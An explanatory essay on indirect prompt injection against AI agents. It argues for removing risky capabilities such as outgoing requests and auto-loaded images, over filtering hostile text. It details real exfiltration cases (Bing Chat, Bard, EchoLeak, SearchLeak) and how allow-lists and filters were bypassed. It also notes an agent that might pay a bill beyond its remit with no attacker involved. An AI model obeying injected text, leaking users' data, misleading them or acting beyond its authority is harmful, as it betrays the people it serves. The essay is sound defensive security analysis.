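# Restricting what AI agents can do, to protect users from manipulation and data theft

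## How an agent can be turned against its user, and three ways to stop it

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, on a user's behalf. A chatbot without tools can give its user a bad answer, but an agent can also send a message, open a page or spend money. To do that work, it has to read material from other people, some of whom may be hostile. A few sentences in an email can make an agent forward its user's private files to a stranger. One defence is to try to recognise the hostile sentences. Another is to take away the action that the attack needs, so that the agent cannot do the damage even if the text deceives it.

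OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, places agents between employees and ordinary software. Its example is an office that processes invoices, where a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee sees that renewal would be a new commitment and refers it to someone senior. Ordinary software stops because its rules do not cover the case. An agent may infer that renewal would keep the invoices moving, and try to pay. This can happen without an attacker, because the agent has more freedom than ordinary software and is less able than an employee to tell where its job ends.

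The model at the centre of an agent only produces output such as text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and documents and connects it to tools. Anything the harness lets the model do, such as showing a link, loading an image or making a payment, is called an affordance. Developers can remove an affordance without changing the model.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

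A model works from its context, the text it receives before it answers. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the harness joins the text of the page to the user's request and passes both to the model. If an attacker controls some of the outside text, the model can mistake it for instructions. Microsoft, in an account of its own defences, calls this indirect prompt injection. The word "indirect" distinguishes this attack, in which the user is the victim, from one in which the user is the attacker. The hostile text can arrive in an email, a shared document or the data that a tool returns, and it needs no special format, so even a plain text file can carry it.

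David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older weakness. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command on the database behind the site. Programmers can prevent this by giving the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both instructions and documents. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or mark the outside text as data, and both measures help. But David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that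 an outsider can trick it into using.

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people value AI models because they follow instructions in text, but the models cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

Newer models ignore crude commands more often than older ones, and attackers have adjusted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. It describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported to the company. The attack looked like a routine work email about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

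### What a web address gives away

Many of these attacks end with a web address. MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference page for web developers, compares the parts of a web address to those of a postal address. The domain, which identifies the server, is like the city. The path, which identifies something on that server, is like the building. Parameters, which may follow a question mark, give the server extra details as names and values, and are like the apartment number.

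OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) uses a made-up address to show the danger. Its parts are:

| Part | In OpenAI's example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `attacker.example` | Directs the request to the attacker's server |
| Path | `/collect` | Names a place on that server |
| Parameter | `data`, with something private as its value | Carries the private information |

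Opening a page sends its server a request that includes the URL's path and parameters, and servers commonly log the URLs that visitors request. If an agent can see the user's email address, and an attacker persuades it to put that email address into the parameter and request the resulting URL, the attacker can then read the email address in the log, even if the server returns no page. The user may notice nothing, since software often makes such requests in the background, for example to load an image or preview a link.

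Chat assistants often write their answers in markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. The app that displays the answer converts the notation into formatted content, so a model that produces only text can still put a working link or an image on the user's screen.

### Taking data and deceiving people

Exfiltration is security engineers' term for sending private data to someone who should not have it. In its purest form, the user plays no part. While the user waits for a summary, the agent reads something private and passes it on, perhaps in the parameters of a URL.

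In another kind of attack, the user carries out the last step. Phishing means deceiving a person into giving up credentials, data or money, often through a link, and an assistant can make the deception more credible. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails carried an ordinary lure for the human reader, a password-protected attachment, along with hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, a change to a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker, even though the assistant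 had sent nothing to anyone. The report shows that attackers are trying this, but not how widespread the campaign was or how often the method works.

The two harms can overlap, and some attacks fit neither. A link can carry private data in its parameters and leak it when the user clicks. An agent with a payment tool may be tricked into paying the wrong party on its own, which takes the user's money without taking data or deceiving the user.

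### A way in and a way out

OpenAI analyses all of these cases with a model from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A sink can also be called an outlet, because data or harm can leave the system through it. In the made-up address above, the source is whatever text persuaded the agent, and the outlet is the agent's ability to request a page.

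Willison divides the conditions for data theft more finely, into access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Access to private data matters because an agent with nothing private to read has little to leak. But an attacker can deceive the user without any private data, through the answer on the user's screen.

Cutting off either the source or the outlets stops the attack. The source is hard to cut off because reading strangers' text is often the agent's whole job, as with an assistant that sorts incoming mail. Outlets are easier to remove, but they are numerous, and some are hard to spot. Microsoft mentions covert channels, in which the attacker learns one bit of information, a yes or a no, from whether the agent used a tool.

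### One email, three responses

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple example. An email assistant reads new messages, can search the rest of the inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains an instruction to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The spam email is the source, and the tool for sending mail is the outlet.

A content filter tries to recognise harmful text and block it. In this case it might examine the spam email before the model reads it. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. If the filter misses the email, the model reads the instruction with all its tools still available. OpenAI considers well-developed attacks very hard to catch this way, because catching them is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

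Confirmation lets an action go ahead only after the user approves it. The email may still trick the model into writing the message to the attacker, but the harness holds the message and shows it to the user. Outlook works roughly this way. Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email there, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This protects users only if they check what they are approving, and Meta lists the user who blindly confirms a warning among the ways its own scheme can fail. OpenAI also notes in its guide for companies that approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

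Affordance removal makes the action impossible in the software around the model, whatever the model outputs. Here the developer would give the assistant no tool for sending mail. The spam email can still trick the model into trying to forward the inbox, but the harness has no function for doing so. However, the assistant can no longer answer routine mail for the user, and if it can still request web addresses, it might leak the same messages that way.

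Vendors do make such changes. Willison (2026) describes an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the tool's ability to follow links in the pages it fetched.

### What each response can guarantee

Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the system contains a model that behaves unpredictably. The guarantee covers only that attack. For example, removing the send tool guarantees that the assistant will not forward the inbox by email, but it does not prevent data from leaking through images or links.

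Content filters are probabilistic. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic defences, and classes methods that detect injections as probabilistic because they rely on heuristics. Removal is deterministic. Confirmation is a mixture, because the software pauses every time but the person's answer can vary with the time of day and the number of earlier warnings. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts defences by where they sit in the system and reaches a compatible ranking, in which redesigning how an agent carries out its tasks gives stronger guarantees than working on the prompt because the redesign explicitly constrains what the agent does.

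Researchers usually compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that reach their goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Both measures can make a defence look better than it is. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks use fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defence. They also find the tasks too simple. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular of these benchmarks, require the agent to revise its plan or permissions along the way, so a rigid defence loses less utility in the test than it might in use.

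### Is an allow-list a removal or a filter?

An allow-list is a list of the only destinations or actions the software permits. If the email assistant keeps its send tool but can write only to the user's colleagues, the software inspects every outgoing message and rejects any to other people, which looks a lot like filtering. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) similarly groups the "hand-rolled allowlist" with defensive prompts and calls neither deterministic.

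That seems too harsh, at least by Microsoft's own definition. The notation that Xiang and colleagues use for an agent's permissions shows the difference. They write one step of an agent's work as e = (a, I, O), where a is the action, I its inputs and O its outputs. A policy π gives π(e) = 1 if the step may go ahead. If the send tool is removed, π(e) is never 1 when the action is sending. With an allow-list, π(e) is 1 for sending only if the recipient, one of the inputs, is on the list. The same step always gets the same answer, whatever the spam email says. A content filter has to judge the email's wording, which the attacker can rephrase indefinitely.

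An allow-list is therefore best treated as a partial removal. It closes the outlet to every destination except those on the list, so its strength depends on what the list contains. Even one entry can allow a leak. Willison also reports a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The inbox displayed the messages in a way that could leak data through images. OpenAI explains that lists of trusted websites have a comparable weakness. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check that looks only at the first domain may let a request travel on to the attacker.

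It also matters who maintains the list. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent, which enforces permissions in software but lets a second language model revise them after reading unrestricted outside material. An attacker can aim hostile text at that second model, which makes the permissions about as reliable as a filter. People can also leave gaps when they maintain the rules. The Microsoft post recommends FIDES, which labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. The check is deterministic, but if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public.

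## The argument for removing capabilities instead of filtering content

Closing an outlet gives a firmer guarantee than filtering, but it also takes a function away from users. The argument that they should accept the loss has four premises:

1. Neither models nor filters reliably recognise injected instructions.
2. An injected instruction does harm only through an outlet.
3. Outlets are fewer than the possible phrasings of an attack, and developers can close them in code that the model cannot override.
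4. The protection is worth more than the lost function.

Companies that build agents already accept much of this argument. Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its defences, and designs its systems so that they do not harm customers. It compares this to older software protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs. But Microsoft still uses filters. Each of the argument's premises also has exceptions.

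### How often attacks still succeed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all 12, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Newer models resist injection much better. The best figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September. Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 contest attacks that worked on many models and set them in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would, for example, steal data or make an unintended payment. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least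 once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that almost 3% of attempts succeeded. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they do not show whose model is safer.

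Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. That is fair on these figures, and models no longer simply obey whatever they read. But the scores depend heavily on which attacks are used. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, most likely because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

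The contestants also did not write these attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. An attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1, as Nasr and colleagues adapted to their 12 defences, might therefore do better than 1.0%.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A filter that misses few attacks can still fail often, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

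1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter that stops 95% will more likely than not fail at least once within 14 attempts. Willison notes that vendors often advertise a rate of about 95%, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The formula closely fits the results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, from which the formula predicts 1.0% after 15 attempts, the same as the measured figure. It fits badly for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports results from February 2026 for that model when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts that success would be practically certain by the 200th attempt. The measured figure was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards,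 presumably because some of the tasks withstood every attack. The formula can also underestimate attackers' success, because it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If Fable 5.1's rate applied and the outcomes were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one agent would obey the email, even though each user's risk would be below 0.1%. A company that runs agents for millions of people therefore has more reason to worry about rare failures than any one of its users does.

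### An attack needs somewhere to go

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A single tool can combine all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see.

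Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks between April 2023 and June 2025, on products from companies including Google, Amazon, Slack and OpenAI. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data had left. This is decent evidence that theft depends on such a route, since closing it stopped attacks that the models had not resisted. Vendors tended to find these routes one at a time, after someone had reported them.

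Meta turned the trifecta into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a file. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that spends money or deletes records without sending any data to the attacker. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

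| Properties kept | Agent | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | It asks before it books or pays, and opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it has composed |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms | Its browser holds none of the user's logged-in sessions, and it sees little private information |
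| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | It reads only material whose authors pass a check |

Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a task. For example, it could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

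Meta says its rule deterministically reduces the severity of the risks, but when a developer applies the rule by asking the user to confirm actions, as with the travel assistant, the protection still depends on what the user decides. By contrast, if the research assistant's browser has no logged-in sessions, the assistant cannot use the user's accounts, even if someone approves it.

Neither scheme stops hostile text from deceiving the user through the assistant's answer. Unlike theft or an unauthorised action, this deception needs no outlet beyond the answer itself, which a developer cannot remove without removing the assistant. Meta acknowledges this and classes misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of injection, but Barracuda's case of a false change to a supplier's payment details suggests that such misinformation can be expensive.

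### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in an experiment. "Egress" means traffic that leaves a system. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download, let it request web addresses, and gave it made-up private data.

In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The software fetched the page automatically and put its text into the model's context, including parts a reader might never see, such as the page's description of itself. The text included an instruction to send the private data to the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues varied which of four parts of the page contained the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instruction called for one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times,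 for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of those runs, the answer on the user's screen looked harmless. A filter that checked only the answers would therefore have missed almost all of the leaks. In another 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the hostile text must have caused the contacts.

The 88% counts any request to the attacker's server, whether or not it carried private data. When the instruction called for a single request, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and in 97% the first request contained something sensitive. When the instruction called for several requests, the agent made contact in only 185 of 240 runs, because the small model often failed to follow the longer task.

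Lan and colleagues then added defences, one at a time or in combination, to a simple version of the attack. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt to send data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt, telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 57% | 57% |
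| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on outgoing addresses | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text in addresses | 0% | 0% |

With the allow-list, the hostile text deceived the model in all 30 runs, but the software blocked all 30 requests. The allow-list does not rely on the model to resist deception, as the hardened prompt and the tags do. Even together, those two defenses failed more than half the time.

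However, the two filters on outgoing addresses also recorded no leaks, so this part of the experiment does not show that removal works better than every kind of filter. The filters' results are hard to interpret. The keyword filter detected an attempt in only 23% of runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the private data in a form the filter did not recognise, but then the data should have leaked. The other filter recorded no attempts, which is odd, because a check on finished requests should not affect what a model tries to send. Zero leaks in 30 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, which matters for the filters but not for the allow-list, because its code rejects every address that is not on the list.

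The conditions favoured the attacker, because the private data was already in the model's context and the prompt contained little except an explanation of how to use the tool. Lan and colleagues made the allow-list test easier for the defence by choosing a destination that was plainly not among the list's four domains. They warn that a real attacker might send data through a compromised trusted site, and they did not test less obvious routes, such as the lookups that turn a domain name into a server's address. They also measured only leaks, not how many legitimate requests such a short list would block.

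The 88% figure comes from a small model and is a poor guide to current products. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might leak even more, because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. The Gray Swan results suggest the opposite, at least for Claude. The difference between asking a model not to send data and blocking the request when the model tries to send it still applies to current products.

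### Can developers find every outlet?

The weakest of the four premises is that outlets are few enough to close. Willison recommends breaking up the trifecta, but he also says that the ways a tool might communicate externally are "almost limitless". The covert channels Microsoft describes, in which using a tool is itself the signal, are especially hard to list.

An attacker can phrase an attack in a new way at any time but cannot add a tool to someone else's agent. A developer who controls the agent's tools can start with none and permit only those the task needs. The developer then has to understand those few tools rather than imagine every possible leak. Blocking a route by which data could leave also stops future attacks that rely on that route. When an outside researcher showed Microsoft that Copilot could leak data through images, the company blocked that route in code and took similar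 steps against other routes, including certain untrusted links.

Removing capabilities works only if somebody designs the whole agent. Many users now assemble their own through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools from different suppliers. Even if each supplier has secured its own tool, the combination can have all three parts of the trifecta. Willison says vendors cannot protect these users, who have to avoid the combination themselves.

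*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents that operate a computer through its screen act by clicks and keystrokes, which are too low-level for sensible rules. Software can easily block a tool called "send payment", but it has much more trouble telling whether a click at a certain spot on the screen will pay a bill or close a window. Security researchers call this a semantic gap, because the rule applies to the click rather than to the payment that does the harm.

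Models are also most vulnerable to prompt injection when they use a screen. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded after 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. Fine-grained removal is therefore easiest in the settings where attacks on the best model succeed least often. For agents that use a screen, developers have to use cruder restrictions, such as Meta's browser with no logged-in sessions.

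### Why not rely on refusal, or on layers?

OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass on secrets from a conversation. In most cases it knows of, these attacks fail because the model's safety training makes it refuse. If so, removing functions may seem a large sacrifice to stop the rest.

This evidence covers only the attacks OpenAI knows about. The Silent Egress runs suggest that users often can't see successful leaks and so are unlikely to report them, whereas a refusal may well appear in the answer. The known cases could therefore make refusal look more reliable than it is, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

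OpenAI does not rely on refusal alone either, and its reason comes from the comparison with social engineering. It asks readers to imagine a customer support worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but talks all day to outsiders, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but still expects that someone will eventually talk the worker into a bad refund, so its software limits how much the worker can give each customer and flags emails that look like phishing. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and build them.

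The comparison with a support worker is a good one, partly because it makes removal look less extreme. The employer still allows refunds but removes the ability to give very large ones. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how widely a trick can work. A trick that fools one support worker may fail on the next, but thousands of users may have agents that run on the same model, so a trick that works on one agent may work on many. That makes firm limits more important for agents than for people. OpenAI does expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but it adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

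Another objection is that several imperfect defences together may work better than any single measure. Anthropic's results with Opus 5 support this. The Decoder reports that in 129 browser scenarios, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and 0% once Anthropic added two layers of defence. One layer scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. Both are filters that can make mistakes, yet with them Anthropic reached 0% in this test without removing the browser.

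If layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25%. Anthropic's two layers examine different things, which should help, but an attacker who knows about both can look for an attack that gets past both. Added safeguards have achieved much less in other tests. With Opus 4.6, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

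The need for layered defence is a good argument against relying on removal alone, but it does not justify leaving an unnecessary outlet open. Meta describes its own rule as a supplement to other security measures and calls layered defence critical. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them and uses probabilistic ones elsewhere. The sensible order is to remove the outlets that a task does not need, so that filters have less to protect, and then put filters and confirmation around the rest. On that reading, "instead of filtering" overstates the case for removal.

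### When the lost function is worth it

Whether the protection justifies the loss depends on the outlet. Suppose that an agent meets n attacks a year that aim at a particular outlet, that each succeeds with probability p despite the model's training and any filters, and that each success costs the user L. The expected loss is n × p × L. If closing the outlet would prevent that loss, and the function is worth V a year to the user, closing it makes sense when

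n × p × L > V

How much a user can expect to lose depends heavily on the model. In a made-up example, an agent meets 20 attacks a year, each of which would cost its user $10,000 if it succeeded. If 0.07% of attacks succeed, the expected loss is $140 a year, which many people would accept for an assistant that answers their mail, but few would accept the $6,000 a year expected at a 3% success rate.

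Better models therefore weaken the case for removal even if they never become perfectly reliable, especially for minor, reversible mistakes. But L can be so large that even a very low p leaves too much risk, as when a single successful attack could empty a bank account or expose medical records. A low average loss also does not reduce the harm to the person who is attacked.

The inequality also leaves out partial restrictions, such as the refund limit in OpenAI's example. If most legitimate refunds are small, limiting their size reduces L a great deal and V only slightly. An allow-list of web addresses can do the same when an agent needs only a few sites. If an agent's job is to search the whole web, a short list would remove most of the value, and the developer would do better to keep private data away from the agent.

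## Images and link previews that load by themselves

Automatic loading of outside images is one of the easiest features for users to give up, because most answers from a chat assistant don't need such images. Loading just one can send the contents of several emails to an attacker's server. Vendors began restricting this in 2023, so there are now several years of evidence about which restrictions work.

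### How a picture carries data out

The model writes the image's address, the user's software requests it, and whoever owns the server reads the request. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a 2023 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, demonstrates this on the assistant that Microsoft then offered in its search engine. Rehberger put hostile text on a web page, in a place where a reader's comment or an advertisement could appear. Bing Chat read the page, and its answer included a markdown image whose address pointed to Rehberger's server and contained a summary of the page and the conversation. The browser requested the image immediately, as browsers do with any image, without the user clicking anything. The image did not appear until a couple of turns later in the conversation, when the user would have had little reason to connect it with the page.

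The server can reply with a one-pixel image, or with nothing, in which case the user sees at most a broken image. A single request can carry a lot of data. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a security company's report on an email assistant, describes one answer that leaked the full text of several emails and another that leaked parts of more than 40.

Data could leave through the software that displayed the answer, so a developer who reviews an agent's tools one by one can miss this route.

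Messaging apps have a similar weakness. When someone pastes a link into Slack or Discord, the service fetches the page to show its title and a preview picture, which programmers call unfurling. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that a chatbot in such a channel can leak private data just by posting a link that contains it, because the service requests the address before anyone clicks. Software that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages. This stops the automatic request, and readers lose only the title and picture. The data can still leak if somebody follows the link.

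### Four restrictions, from strictest to loosest

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it breaks or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never load outside images | The app sends no image request to an outside server, whatever the model writes | Answers cannot show photographs, charts or logos from the web |
| Load an image only after a click | No image leaks data silently | Every picture costs a click, and a deceived user may click |
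| Load images only from listed domains | The app sends image requests only to servers on the list | Other images disappear, and a listed server may store or forward what it receives |
| Load images through a proxy | The image's owner does not see the user's network address | Pictures still appear, but the proxy may pass the private data on |

Developers usually enforce a list of allowed domains with a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with the page. For each kind of content, such as images or scripts, the rules name the domains from which the browser may load it. If the model writes an image address on any other domain, a browser that enforces the policy will not send the request. However, Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, warns in its developer manual that not every browser enforces these policies. A phone app that displays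 the model's answers without a browser needs its own equivalent check. The policy also doesn't control what a server on an allowed domain does after it receives a request.

An image proxy is a server that fetches images for readers. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes GitHub's proxy. When a user saves a document that contains outside images, GitHub rewrites each image's address to point to the proxy and adds a signature that only GitHub can produce. The proxy fetches an image only if the signature is valid. Without this check, it would fetch any address the model wrote, including one that contained private data. The attacker would then receive that data, and the proxy would hide only the user's network address.

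Software can also enforce these rules by deleting images from the answer before the user sees it. This is less reliable than blocking the request, because the code has to recognise every notation that a browser will turn into an image. Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, had this problem in 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, Rehberger found that the tool was loading outside images again after an earlier fix. He suspected it might never have stopped doing so for one notation, since the tool had no Content Security Policy. The number of notations is finite, so a careful developer can cover them all.

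### The first fixes, in 2023

Rehberger reported the Bing Chat flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. His earlier attacks no longer worked, apparently because a new Content Security Policy allowed images from only four Bing domains. Blocking all images would have been awkward for Microsoft because Bing Chat could create pictures and had to load them.

Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* records that Rehberger reported the same flaw in Claude on 12 July 2023 and that Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. Anthropic changed Claude to load an image only after the user pressed a button labelled "Show Image". Rehberger considered this fix imperfect but enough to stop the automatic leak. Pressing the button could still leak data, and a user who has asked about a sales report and is offered a chart has good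 reason to press it.

OpenAI at first declined to fix the problem in ChatGPT. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, describes a check it introduced that December, in which the app asked an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before showing the image. Willison called this "half-baked" because an attacker might still hide data in a part of the address that the check missed, and because the iPhone app did not yet have the check. OpenAI's check was a filter, whereas Microsoft had used a list. OpenAI later added a check against a public index of web addresses and published a paper on the method. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger praised the paper for its openness.

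Google's assistant Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, provided an early warning that a list of allowed domains can fail to prevent data theft. Its policy allowed images only from google.com and its subdomains, all of which belonged to Google. But Google let anyone run a small program on one of those subdomains, and such a program could collect the data, as Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard*. Google said that it had fixed the reported problem.

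### Google's rule for Gemini

By 2025 Google had adopted the strictest of the four restrictions for its main assistant, Gemini. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that Gemini identifies the addresses of external images and does not render the images. The rule covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software. Google published the paper on 13 June, two days after the public disclosure of EchoLeak, a serious flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak data through images. Google stated that EchoLeak did not apply to Gemini.

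Gemini applies a fixed rule to images, but Google treats links more leniently. It checks them with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. This difference makes sense because an image can load without the user deciding anything, while a link is often what the user asked for.

Some outside evidence supports Google's account. Researchers at the security company Tenable looked for ways to get data out of Gemini and found that Google had filtered or restricted images, links and other features of its answers. The restriction seems to have worked, since the researchers turned to the assistant's browsing tool instead, where they found a leak. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) still lists the cleaning of web addresses among Google's deterministic defences, along with confirmation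 and limits on how tools may be combined.

Google's rule did not cover every product that used Gemini. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for searching a company's files, could leak emails, calendars and documents through images. The security company Noma reported the problem in June 2025, the month Google published its rule, but it was not fixed until November. Also that November, Willison relayed a complaint that Antigravity, Google's new tool for programmers, leaked data through images too. Google had told the person who reported the leak that the behaviour was intended, although its own page about Antigravity listed data leaks among the known problems it was working on. Evidently, each app that displays a model's answers needs the restriction separately.

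### How a list of permitted domains fails

When images and link previews can load only from a list of allowed domains, leaked data could still reach anyone who can learn what a request to any of those domains contained. Adding a domain can enlarge this group but never shrink it, and one domain whose requests an outsider can see is enough to leak data. The known failures differ mainly in how an outsider became able to see those requests.

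**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's email and files, so it may read an outsider's email while working on an unrelated request. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make it leak internal data without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three defences. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. Code that deleted outside links from answers did not cover one of markdown's notations. The Content Security Policy blocked images from the attacker's own domain, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any outside page on request to make a preview. The browser could therefore send its request to Teams, and Microsoft's server would then contact the attacker.

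Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked notation from outside material before the model reads it. They also recommend stricter security policies, which would address the route by which data leaves.

A year later, another entry on a Microsoft list failed in the same way. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's search tool for companies, which required the user to click one link to Microsoft's own website. The list permitted every Bing address, and one Bing feature looks up a picture by having Bing's server fetch it from any address the user supplies. The attack also got past another safeguard, because Microsoft's code made images harmless only after an answer was complete. The browser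 displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it sent the image request before the safeguard ran. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

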